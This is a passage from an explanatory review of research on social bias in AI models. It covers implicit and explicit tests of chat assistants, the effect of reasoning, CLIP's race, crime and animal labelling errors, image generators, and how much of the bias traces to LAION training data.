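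| Task | Kumar and colleagues' label | Lowest and highest score among the assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which of two people gets a role or resource | Explicit | 0.91–1.00 |
| Say which of two sentences is more plausible | Explicit | 0.16–0.82 |
| Write a short comparison or essay | Semi-explicit | 0.32–0.98 |
| Complete a sentence about a group | Implicit | 0.57–0.99 |
| Pick the group that fits a description | Implicit | 0.99–1.00 |
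| Pick the most logical next sentence | Implicit | 0.15–0.38 |
| Assign two invented people to two roles | Implicit | 0.07–0.98 |

Scores can depend heavily on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16 on plausibility and 0.99 on descriptions, so either test alone would be misleading.

The study's figures don't support its main claim, that assistants avoid stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones. Four of the seven assistants had a higher average score on the explicit tasks. The largest gap that Kumar and colleagues highlight also contradicts the claim: GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.00 on choosing between two people and 0.57 on completing sentences. They tested no base models, so they can't show that post-training caused any of the differences. They all work at Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products.

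The scores also depend on which replies are counted. The scores for choosing between two people exclude refusals and off-topic replies, and are based on 136 to 1,361 answers per assistant out of 2,478 prompts. A score of 0.5 is also not neutral for every task, because the next-sentence task offers three options and random choice would give 0.33.

Several prompts come close to requesting a stereotype. The role-assignment prompt tells the assistant to rely on "common societal perceptions", and another asks which caste best fits the description "pure and sacred". An assistant that answers "Brahmin", the priestly caste, may simply be reporting the traditional caste ranking.

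A finding about refusals is more convincing because it compares prompts of the same form. Assistants refused to match a group with a negative description more often than with a positive one (13.6% vs. 3.4% for race, and 8.7% vs. 1.0% for caste). An assistant may therefore decline to call a low caste polluted but still call a high caste pure, which implies much the same ranking. For social class and accent, assistants almost never refused either kind of prompt.

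### Does reasoning before answering help?

Many current assistants write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave Bai and colleagues' word association test to four families of assistants, with and without this reasoning. They chose 15 stereotypes on which earlier models had shown consistent bias and tested each one 50 times.

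| Assistant | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the score by about 70% for Claude and made no significant difference for Gemini or Llama. The results for Claude and Gemini are the most reliable because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The OpenAI figures compare two different models, and Llama was only told to think step by step.

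Apsel and Jones then repeated the test with words unrelated to social groups. People rate "cause" as neutral, but it often appears next to bad things, as in "cause damage", and assistants tended to pair it with negative words. Reasoning didn't reduce this tendency in any of the four families, so it apparently doesn't weaken word associations in general. More plausibly, as Apsel and Jones also suggest, reasoning lets some assistants apply what they learned about stereotypes in post-training. Reasoning had the largest effect on the link between race and guilt and no effect on skin tone, where words like "dark" and "light" have obvious other meanings. That fits Sun and colleagues' idea that an assistant must detect a social meaning before its training can take effect.

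Other results are less encouraging. In Kumar and colleagues' data, Grok 4.1 was less biased with reasoning when it wrote essays (0.72 with reasoning, 0.98 without) but slightly more biased when it assigned roles (0.96 with, 0.89 without). *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports word association tests of ten models on medical topics. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.32 and its standard model 0.47. Some of the written reasoning defended the stereotype, for instance by asserting that a group of patients had historically been less compliant.

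### Hidden bias or word association?

One reading is that post-training hides bias. The assistant learns which statements to reject, but the associations from pretraining remain and affect its answers whenever a question doesn't look like a test of prejudice. The stable probabilities in Yahia and colleagues' models and the dialect results support this reading.

The other reading is that implicit tests measure which words tend to occur together and are weak evidence of how an assistant would treat people. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* makes a similar case about people, noting that many associations found on implicit tests also appear in ordinary text. Bai and colleagues don't want a model with no implicit bias, because it might not be able to recognise a stereotype.

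The evidence on decisions is mixed. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 invent two people and then assign them to two roles, such as leading a workshop on weddings and leading one on management. GPT-4 tended to follow the stereotype, and a one-point rise in its score on a word-association task multiplied the odds of a stereotypical decision by 2.68. But GPT-4 did the association and decision tasks in the same prompt, so it may partly have been staying consistent with word pairs it had just written.

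Jia and colleagues found that 66.4% of the decisions in their medical scenarios followed the stereotype, where 50% would be neutral. They write in their abstract that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices, but the odds ratios they report are all below 1, which means that stronger associations went with fewer such choices. The researchers suggest that obvious stereotypes trigger the assistant's safety training. On health insurance, the association was as strong as the scale allows, yet GPT-4o's decisions leaned slightly against the stereotype. On religion, the models' associations were weak, but their decisions were more biased than on any other topic.

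A high association score is therefore poor evidence that an assistant will discriminate, especially when the test uses ambiguous words like "black" and "white". This objection applies less to the dialect studies, in which the assistant judges a person or a text and only the dialect changes. Good results on explicit tests are also poor evidence of fairness, since GPT-4 passed such tests and still assigned roles by stereotype.

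How much bias an assistant shows seems to depend on the form of the request. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 about one person at a time, most of the bias disappeared. It said yes to women studying science 91% of the time and to women studying humanities 100%, a much smaller gap than when it had to divide the subjects between a man and a woman. Kondapally and colleagues also found smaller gaps when assistants rated one tweet at a time. An office manager who asks an assistant which of two applications is better therefore runs a higher risk of a biased answer than one who asks about each application separately.

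## What biases do popular image models show?

CLIP labels a photograph by choosing, from the user's list, the label whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. The software usually puts each label into a phrase first, such as "a photo of a nurse". OpenAI trained the model on 400 million pictures with text from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). Each training step compared 32,768 pairs and pushed each picture's embedding away from the embeddings of the other pictures' captions.

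The user's list of labels is therefore part of the system. Before softmax turns the similarities into shares, the software multiplies them by a factor that training sets, with a maximum of 100. At that maximum, a small difference in similarity becomes a large difference in share. These are invented figures for a photograph of a white boy:

| Label | Similarity | Share without "child" on the list | Share with "child" on the list |
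|---|---|---|---|
| white man | 0.22 | 27% | 2% |
| thief | 0.23 | 73% | 5% |
| child | 0.26 | – | 94% |

The picture is equally similar to "thief" with either list, but the boy gets an insulting label with the shorter list and the correct one with the longer list.

### OpenAI's tests on faces

Radford and colleagues had CLIP label 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a dataset of faces designed to be balanced by race, gender and age. CLIP chose from 14 labels for combinations of race and gender, three for crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four for animals ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). All the photographs showed people, and a face doesn't show whether someone is a criminal, so every choice of a crime or animal label was a demeaning error.

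An animal label won for 4.9% of the faces and a crime label for 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. The results differed widely by race:

| Race in FairFace | Crime labels | Animal labels |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

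CLIP gave animal labels, which echo an old racist insult, to Black faces almost twice as often as to the group with the next-highest rate. The margin of error for the Black faces' rate is only about two percentage points. The crime labels are more surprising, because White faces received them most often.

A likely explanation is that "white" is a weak label. CLIP named the correct race for 58.3% of White faces and 91.3% of all others. Yet a simple classifier that Radford and colleagues trained on the same embeddings was right for 93.4% of White faces, so the pictures contain enough information and the problem is the written label. Perhaps people seldom mention in captions that someone is white. If the correct label matches a face poorly, CLIP is more likely to choose a wrong one, whatever it is. *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that CLIP recognised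 White faces less well than others.

The crime figures therefore can't show whether CLIP associates White people with crime more than Black people, because they depend on both how strongly CLIP matches faces to the word "criminal" and how weakly it matches them to the competing labels. The same explanation makes the animal result look worse. White faces had the weakest correct label, so they should also have received the most animal labels, but Black faces received them more than twice as often as White faces did.

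An ordinary accuracy test would have missed all this. CLIP identified gender correctly for more than 95% of the faces in every racial group.

### Adding the word "child"

People under 20 were the most likely to receive a crime or animal label. Radford and colleagues suspected the list, which offered no label for a child, and repeated the test with "child" added. These are the percentages of each age group that received a crime or animal label:

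| Age | Original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Adding the label "child" removed most of the errors for young children and half of those for teenagers. It made almost no difference for adults, because "child" doesn't fit them any better than the labels already on the list. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, a separate OpenAI paper on the same tests, call the choice of labels "class design". They argue that users need to learn to do this carefully, because any developer can invent a category and CLIP will always return some result. They also question whether anyone should sort faces into such categories at all.

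Sensible users may have reason to include "gorilla" or "thief" in a list of labels for photographs of people. A family sorting its photographs from a trip to the zoo has good reason to include both animals and people, and Radford and colleagues mention a shop that uses CLIP to pick out shoplifters.

The threshold for accepting a label also affects which biases appear. OpenAI tested CLIP on official portraits of members of the US Congress, giving it 300 occupations and keeping every label whose probability exceeded a threshold. At 4%, the top labels for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. With a different list, compiled from the output of three commercial labelling services, CLIP attached "executive" and "doctor" more often to men and words about hair more often to women. The only occupations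 it attached more often to women were newscaster, television presenter, newsreader and judge.

These tests are from 2021, and developers have released many newer image models. But CLIP's weights haven't changed, so anyone who downloads the same version today gets the same behaviour.

A more recent test shows that the way a user crops a picture can matter as much as the list. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) compares whole faces with crops of the area around the eyes. These are the shares of men and women that two versions of CLIP labelled correctly:

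| Version and picture | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, whole face | 97.6% | 93.7% |
| ViT-L/14, eye area | 98.8% | 54.9% |
| ResNet-50, whole face | 94.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-50, eye area | 99.0% | 33.9% |

On the cropped images, which gave less information, both versions of CLIP defaulted to "male", and the smaller one mislabelled two thirds of the women. Moving the cut-off between the two labels removed much of the imbalance without changing CLIP's weights. A security camera filming people in masks would produce images much like these crops.

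### Occupations and character

Researchers at Meta built FACET to test image models on what people are doing instead of on their faces alone. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023), in *FACET*, describe 32,000 photographs in which trained annotators marked 50,000 people with one or more of 52 labels, such as "nurse" or "guitarist". The annotators also recorded each person's apparent gender, age and skin tone. For CLIP, Gustafson and colleagues used pictures of one person and measured recall, which is another name for the true positive rate. These were the five largest gaps in each direction:

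| Label | Apparent gender with better recall | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| dancer | women | 21.7 |
| retailer | women | 17.0 |
| gardener | men | 16.4 |
| reporter | women | 16.0 |
| craftsman | men | 13.6 |
| nurse | women | 12.9 |
| student | women | 12.8 |
| laborer | men | 10.3 |
| skateboarder | men | 8.8 |
| person praying | men | 8.8 |

Given 100 photos of male nurses and 100 of female nurses, CLIP would correctly label about 13 more of the women. The standard here is hardly controversial, because the labels have right answers and CLIP should be equally accurate for men and women.

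Some of the gaps, such as those for nurses and laborers, fit stereotypes, but the cause is less certain than the pattern. "Craftsman" and "waiter" are masculine words, and CLIP may have learned simply that a woman who serves food is a "waitress", which could explain the gap of 8.3 points in favour of men for "waiter". Wording can't explain every gap, though, since CLIP recognised a "horseman" more often when the rider looked like a woman. The table also shows only the extremes among 52 labels, and only 21% of the people in FACET look female, so for some jobs the figure for women is probably based on few pictures.

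FACET's results on skin tone come from a different model, Faster R-CNN, which finds people in pictures and is trained specifically for detection. When the box it drew had to match the person closely, it found 85.0% of people with the lightest skin tone and 80.4% of those with the darkest. When a looser match was enough, it found 98.4% and 96.5%.

Many labels have no right answer. Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, call these labels subjective and have a different norm for them. When CLIP chooses between "criminal" and "innocent person", they want the same share of each group to receive each label. They measure the departure from this as the largest difference between any two groups:

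disparity = max |share of group *i* with the label − share of group *j* with the label|

They apply the same rule to pairs such as "doctor" and "nurse" when a dataset doesn't record people's real jobs. This is harder to defend because equal label rates can conflict with correct labels.

Ali and colleagues also review earlier tests. In one, CLIP sorted 10,000 artificial portraits by pairs of adjectives, and its choices linked women and white people with "attractive" and men with "rich". In another, researchers removed gendered words from search queries and found that an average of 6.4 of the top ten pictures showed men. Ali and colleagues point out that such an average can hide bias, because a search for "technician" that returns only men cancels out a search for "home-maker" that returns only women. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) links such search results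 to associations in the embeddings.

For searches, Ali and colleagues tested a remedy that requires no training. The software runs "a photo of a female doctor" and "a photo of a male doctor" as separate searches and takes half the results from each. This worked very well on their mostly balanced datasets, but someone has to know in advance which groups to balance.

### Models trained on pictures alone

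CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so its stereotypes could come from the words. But Steed and Caliskan found human-like biases in two self-supervised models, OpenAI's iGPT and Google's SimCLRv2, which learned from pictures without captions or labels. A model can therefore pick up some associations just from what tends to appear together in photographs, for example if pictures of men more often show offices.

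Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo extended this to 11 models in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*. All the models used the ResNet-50 design and the same training pictures, and differed mainly in their training task. Some learned to solve a geometric puzzle, such as working out how far a picture had been rotated. Others learned to sort pictures into clusters. Contrastive models learned to give two altered copies of the same picture similar embeddings, and most of them also learned to give different pictures dissimilar embeddings.

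Sirotkin and colleagues ran 39 association tests on each model and counted the results with a *p*-value below 0.01. Chance alone would produce fewer than one per model. In the final layer, which people use most often, the rotation model had none, a clustering model called ODC had two, and the contrastive models had between eight and twelve. The researchers suggest that contrastive training strengthens accidental resemblances between pictures, such as similar backgrounds. However, the difference between contrastive and other models was only just significant (*p* = 0.049), and one puzzle-based model was among the most biased. More accurate models were not consistently more biased.

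Like the untrained network in *Privacy-preserving Object Detection*, a model with random weights showed many "biases". To find out why, Sirotkin and colleagues took 13 of these results and scrambled the pixels in the pictures of the groups or objects, which keeps the colours but destroys the content. Eleven of the 13 biases remained. The pictures that stand for "pleasant" tend to be bright and those for "unpleasant" dark, so light skin matches "pleasant" on brightness alone. In nearly all the trained models, the earliest layers, which respond to simple features such as colour, gave similar results. Differences between the training methods appeared mainly in the deeper layers, whose results are better evidence of what a model has learned about people.

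### SigLIP 2 and DINOv2

Google's SigLIP models do the same job as CLIP. For the second generation, Google filtered the training data to balance the numbers of men and women and to weaken links between gender and occupation. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports a test in which the model matches pictures of random objects, such as cars, with either "men" or "women". The older SigLIP chose "men" about 85.5% of the time, 35.5 points above an even split. For a SigLIP 2 model of the same size, the imbalance was 7.3 points.

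This is a large improvement, but on a narrow measure and in the developer's own test. A model can link cars equally with both sexes and still link nursing with women. Google also checked whether SigLIP 2 recognised household objects equally well in rich and poor homes, and found little or no progress over its predecessor. Filtering the training data may matter more than adding to it, since *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) cites evidence that models can learn subtler biases from larger datasets.

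Components that developers add to an image model can introduce their own biases. In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) tested SteerViT, a released system that connects a text reader to an already trained image model. The main version uses DINOv2, Meta's self-supervised model, and leaves its weights unchanged. When a user types "the red car", SteerViT produces a heat map that highlights the car. The researchers gave it grids of four people who differed in race or gender, with prompts that fitted no one person better than the others.

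Given two men and two women, SteerViT picked a man for "the person" 84.6% of the time. Given four women of different races, it picked the Black woman for "the man" 75.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. On artificial portraits, it picked the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often for words for criminals than for words for occupations. It also picked the Black person 12.8 points more often for "the monkey" than for "the dog". The last two figures compare two prompts on the same pictures, so they avoid the problem with OpenAI's crime labels, where the strength of the other labels affected the result.

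With the text reader switched off, DINOv2's heat map favoured neither men nor Black women. Azizi and colleagues therefore attribute the bias to the added connections, which contain 23 million weights. The captions used to train those connections never included the crime words. Without text, DINOv2's heat map can't respond to a word like "criminal", so DINOv2 may still be biased. The result does show that a stereotype can enter after the image model is finished.

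Google trained SigLIP 2 on more balanced data than the older SigLIP, but using it did not make SteerViT more balanced in one test. Azizi and colleagues compared versions of SteerViT built on each generation of SigLIP. For "the person", the version with the older SigLIP picked a woman 37.6% of the time, and the version with SigLIP 2 did so 31.2% of the time.

On ordinary photographs, the link between crime words and Black people shrank to 2.6 points but remained statistically significant. Four other systems that locate things in images from text descriptions, including Meta's SAM 3, did not show this link.

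SteerViT also has a weakness found in CLIP's label lists. The shares in its heat map must add up to one, so it has to point at someone even when the prompt is "the thief". Azizi and colleagues retrained the added weights with an option to point at nothing. At the cut-off they chose, the new version pointed at nothing for 99.8% of the sensitive words it had seen in training, but for only 62% of new ones.

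### Image generators

A text-to-image model typically turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by an embedding of the user's prompt. In many of these models, CLIP's text encoder produces that embedding. A prompt such as "a doctor" doesn't specify the person's sex, age or skin colour, so the model fills them in.

Hugging Face hosts tens of thousands of text-to-image models. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) tested 103 of them, released between August 2022 and December 2024. It reports that general-purpose models have become less biased over time, while models for anime and other art styles have become more biased. General-purpose models were also the most popular, as measured by a score that combines likes and downloads.

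Those results are now out of date, and they provide little evidence about social bias in any case. Vice and colleagues asked each model for pictures of 100 random objects and counted it as biased if, for instance, it added a tree when the prompt mentioned only an apple. Progress on that measure was uneven. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large did better than version 1.4, but Stable Diffusion XL, which had a higher popularity score than either, did worse than both.

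Tests on pictures of people are less encouraging. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four generations of Stable Diffusion on prompts about occupations. The newest, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, had less gender bias on average than its predecessors. But the share of people who looked white rose with each generation, from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 57.1% in 2.1, 60.7% in XL and 62.0% in 3 Medium. Across the four models, this share was lowest for social workers, at 46.8%. It was also somewhat lower in male-dominated jobs than in female-dominated ones, mainly because the models drew more of the engineers, programmers and scientists as Asian.

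Whether 62% is too high depends on the norm. It is far above the share of white people in the world and close to their share of the US population. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses the US census as its standard and compares it with the pictures for particular surnames, places and jobs. The measure is total variation distance:

distance = ½ Σ |share in the pictures − share in the census|

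The sum runs over the racial groups. A distance of 0.31 means that 31% of the pictures would have to show someone of another race to match the census. FLUX Schnell, an open model, came closest at 0.310, followed by Google's Imagen 4 Fast at 0.312. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was the furthest away. A model can thus draw close to the national share of white people overall and still make large errors in who appears where. Imagen 4 Fast drew too few Black people for every prompt where their real share was above 5%, with the largest errors for surnames and places where that share was above 40%. Other errors don't fit a simple stereotype. For example, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo drew too many Asian chief executives and too few Asian nail technicians.

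*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested eight Chinese and Western generators on faces with a neutral expression. By a global standard, nearly all of them drew too few Asian and Black people. Their gender balance varied much more. FLUX, Proteus, Stable Diffusion 3 and Alibaba's Qwen drew mostly men, while SANA and Tencent's Hunyuan drew more than 80% women. Only Kolors and Wan2.1 were roughly balanced. Switching generators may therefore replace a male default with a female one.

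Occupational stereotypes are more consistent. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), gender-neutral prompts produced mostly male doctors and athletes and mostly female nurses and fashion models. Light skin predominated in most jobs. Each model produced only ten pictures per job, so the results for any single model are rough.

In nearly all such studies, a second model guesses the race and gender of the people in the pictures. Its errors affect the figures, and its categories are crude. *BAFIS* (2026), for example, uses a classifier trained on FairFace to sort people into groups such as White, Black, Asian and Indian. The classifier may explain a difference of a few points between two generators, but it is unlikely to explain why a group is almost absent.

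*BAFIS* also compares English and German prompts. All the models it tested favoured white faces in both languages, but the share of white faces from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium rose by about 30% with German prompts. For most groups of jobs, gender bias was lower in German. Yet when the German prompt only named the job, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Playground v2.5 drew more than 80% men, possibly because the plain German word for most jobs is the masculine form.

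Small changes in English wording also affect the bias that image models show, especially in newer models. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, an index of sensitivity to wording rose from 9.6 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and it was higher for jobs that the models associate with women. A publisher who wants to know how a generator will depict nurses therefore has to test several phrasings in the language its illustrators will use.

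## How much of the bias can be traced to the training data?

Google filtered SigLIP 2's training data to balance men and women, and the new model linked random objects with men much less than its predecessor did. This suggests that the data matter a great deal, but Google also changed the training method. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know what the training data contained and what the model learned from it. Some count who appears in the dataset and beside which words, while others test the model's output, as OpenAI did with CLIP's label lists.

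OpenAI never released the 400 million pictures it used to train CLIP, so most studies that combine the two approaches use LAION, a family of public datasets that a non-profit organisation built as an open substitute. LAION consists of web links to pictures, each paired with its caption from the web page. LAION-400M has about 400 million pairs, and LAION-5B has more than five billion, including 2.3 billion in its English subset, LAION-2B-en. The OpenCLIP project has trained models of CLIP's design on these datasets, so anyone can inspect both the data and the models.

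### Who appears in LAION

LAION's files don't record who is in each picture, and hundreds of millions of pictures are too many to label by hand. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* describes how researchers automated the labeling.

1. A detection program drew a box around every person it found. The team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 200 million boxes in 108 million pictures.
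2. Three models that can interpret pictures labelled a sample of three million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. The team kept 100,000 boxes, nearly all of them ones on which the three models agreed, and trained a classifier on them.
3. For race, the team first searched the captions for countries and other terms connected with each of seven groups, to find enough examples of the smaller ones. The remaining steps were much the same.
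4. The two classifiers labelled all 200 million boxes.

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. White people appeared in 28%, about four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. The classifier detected no clear sign of race in more than half of the boxes.

The team then collected the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words about crime and compared the people in them with those in the whole dataset. Men's share was 57% higher than expected, Black people's was 51% higher, and Middle Eastern people's was 206% higher. The shares of White and East Asian people were each 22% lower.

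These figures show which words appear near which people, and the captions don't necessarily accuse anyone. The list includes "acquittal" and "prosecution", so the person pictured may be a lawyer or someone a court has cleared. It also includes "battery", which in web captions probably refers to a phone battery more often than to the crime.

### How wrong are the labels?

Two people checked 648 of the labels. They and the classifier never confused men with women, though they sometimes disagreed about which pictures were unclear. Race was harder to label. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.64 between the classifier and the people, and 0.65 between the two people. The classifier disagreed with people about as much as they disagreed with each other, and better software would not remove that uncertainty.

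Random classifier mistakes blur the differences between groups, so on their own they would make the link with crime words look weaker than it is, but mistakes that depend on the setting can create a link. The race classifier was trained on pictures the team found through words in captions, so it may have learned to recognise clothes and places as well as faces. If it tends to label a soldier in a desert as Middle Eastern, some of the 206% comes from the classifier. The team saw the gender classifier rely on clothing when the person was hardly visible.

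Estimates of the share of men in LAION-5B depend heavily on the classifier used. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million links and found 79,902 usable faces. The estimated share of men was 57% to 61% with one classifier, depending on the part of the dataset, and above 70% with another. The margin of error from sampling was only about half a percentage point, too small to explain the difference. With both classifiers, most of the people were estimated to be aged 20 to 39, and White people were by far the largest racial group, at 50% to 60%.

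Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also measured the link between gender and facial expression, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means the strongest link that the sizes of the groups allow. The link between men and anger scored 0.42. About 60% of the sample were men, so this score means roughly three quarters of the angry faces belonged to men. But the program that recognised expressions was right only 66% of the time on its own test, and if it tends to label men's neutral faces as angry, the true link is weaker.

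### Predicting the model from the data

A simple way to combine the two kinds of audit is to find a stereotype in a model and then look for it in the training data. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*. They checked which faces CLIP retrieved for each of 374 words, then found examples of the same stereotypes in a dataset used to train CLIP models, so the data could be the source. But this method misses stereotypes in the data that the model did not learn.

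*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* goes further by comparing data and model across 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, the team took the pictures with that word in the caption that showed only women or only men:

data bias = pictures showing only women / pictures showing only women or only men

For the CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, they measured whether the word's embedding lay closer to pictures of women or of men:

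model bias = (mean cos(word, women) − mean cos(word, men)) / standard deviation of cos(word, all the pictures)

They then drew the straight line that best predicts the second number from the first. The usual measure of fit is *R*², the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

For one CLIP model, *R*² was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on which set of pictures represented men and women, and was highest with pictures from LAION itself. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models, although the fit was worse for a second list of words, many of them adjectives that often describe things rather than people.

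The team also had two early versions of Stable Diffusion draw 100 pictures for each word and counted the women. *R*² was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other. This consistency is somewhat surprising, since those versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B and the training-data counts came from LAION-400M. The comparison assumes that the two datasets are similar.

The team concludes that the data predict 60% to 70% of the gender bias, which is strong evidence that a model's gender associations follow those in its captions. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who weren't white, so the same percentage may not apply to the link between Black people and crime.

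### Does the model exaggerate?

A high *R*² doesn't mean that a model merely copies its data. These are invented figures:

| Word | Women in the data | Women in the model's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 80% | 95% |
| teacher | 60% | 65% |
| lawyer | 40% | 35% |
| mechanic | 20% | 5% |

The points lie on a straight line, so *R*² is 1 and the data predict the model perfectly. But every difference of 20 percentage points in the data becomes 30 in the model's pictures, which researchers call amplification. Detecting it requires checking both the slope of the line and the overall level. *R*² would also be 1 if the model's share of women were ten percentage points lower than the data's for every word.

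For CLIP, the data bias is a percentage and the model bias is a difference in similarity, so the slope relating them doesn't directly measure amplification. Text generators allow a more direct comparison. *How far can bias go?* compared OLMo 7B with its training data and found that the model under-represented women more than the data did. Kirk and colleagues compared GPT-2 with employment statistics instead, which can't show this kind of amplification because the training text may already differ from the workforce.

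### The other 30% to 40%

Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised *R*² by only one to three points, but the bias left unexplained may still come from the training data. A network starts with random weights, so most of what it later associates with sailors must come from its training examples, perhaps indirectly. For example, if "skipper" seldom appears with a picture of a person but often shares a caption with "sailor", the network can extend its association between "sailor" and men to "skipper". The team left such indirect links for later work.

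Measurement error probably accounts for a good part of the gap. With the same model and the same data, changing the test pictures alone moved *R*² by 14 points. A standard formula describes the effect of noise:

observed *R*² = true *R*² × reliability of the data measure × reliability of the model measure

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that isn't random error. If both measures had a reliability of 0.9, a perfect link would show up as 0.81, and an observed 0.71 would correspond to a true value of 0.88.

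Some of the bias that the data don't explain may come from training itself. In Yahia and colleagues' CrowS-Pairs results, the scores of models that differed only in their random seed varied about half as much as those of models trained on different mixtures of text. The data seem to matter more than chance, but the second group had more models, which tends to widen the range.

### From 400 million pictures to two billion

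Errors in web data may not average out as the dataset grows, though developers often hope they will. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested this on both the data and the models in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*. A program that detects hateful, targeted or aggressive text flagged 0.298% of sampled captions in LAION-400M and 0.344% in the larger LAION-2B-en, a relative increase of 15%. The paper's more cautious figure of about 12% compares the top of the first estimate's margin of error with the bottom of the second's.

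Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) add in *Into the LAION's Den* that filtering out pictures that look unsafe for work leaves some of the hateful captions in place. They suspect that a looser filter contributed to the increase. LAION's makers kept a picture and its caption only if CLIP's similarity score for the two met a threshold, which they lowered from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset.

To test the models, Birhane and colleagues used 597 studio portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts, who had stated their own race and gender. They offered OpenCLIP eight labels: "human being" and the seven crime and animal labels from OpenAI's test. "Criminal" was the top label for 14.0% of Black men when the model was trained on the smaller dataset and 77.4% when it was trained on the larger one. This is 5.5 times as many, which the paper describes as a fivefold increase. The paper also says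 that "criminal" nearly tripled for these men, which refers to its average probability rising from 0.22 to 0.65. For Black women, the share with "criminal" as the top label rose from 21.2% to 41.3%.

That result came from one model design. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, repeated the test on 14 models. These were 14 saved versions of five designs, and only three designs had versions trained on both datasets. This is how often "criminal" was the top label for men, first with 400 million pictures and then with two billion:

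| Design | Black | Latino | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 151 million weights | 99% → 80% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% | 89% → 10% |
| ViT-B/16, 150 million weights | 89% → 49% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% | 42% → 10% |
| ViT-L/14, 428 million weights | 12% → 77% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% | 0% → 29% |

With more training data, the two smaller model designs used "criminal" less often, while the large one used it far more often. The starting figure for Black men is 12% here rather than the earlier 14%, probably because it is an average over two saved versions. The "65%" increase for Black men in the abstract is in percentage points.

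Whether the bias got better or worse also depends on the norm used to judge it. In ViT-B/32, the rate for Black men fell by 20 points, but the gap between Black and White men widened from 10 points to 46. This is an improvement if the goal is fewer insults, but not if it is equal treatment.

The increase in the large model is less dramatic when compared with changes in the other labels. For Black men, "criminal" gained 63 points, "suspicious person" lost 65, and "human being" hardly changed. The model trained on less data already gave most of these men an insulting label, and the one trained on more data gave them a different insulting label. White women had the largest drop in "human being", at 56 points. That label may be weak because people rarely write "human being" under a portrait, which also seems to be the problem with "white" in OpenAI's test.

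The models differed in more than the amount of data. Those with the larger dataset saw 32 to 34 billion examples during training, counting repeats, while those with the smaller one saw about 13 billion. The larger dataset was also filtered more loosely. Birhane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a different choice of labels or model design could reverse their findings, and the 2024 results confirmed this for model design. The tests are good evidence that adding data doesn't reliably remove insulting labels, but weak evidence that it makes them more common.

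### Which dataset, and how carefully filtered?

Comparing many more models can separate the effects better. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Washington ran 26 association tests about pleasantness on 131 CLIP models, which covered 26 training datasets and 55 designs. They then used a regression to estimate how much the effect size *d* depended on the dataset family, the amount of data, the design and the number of weights.

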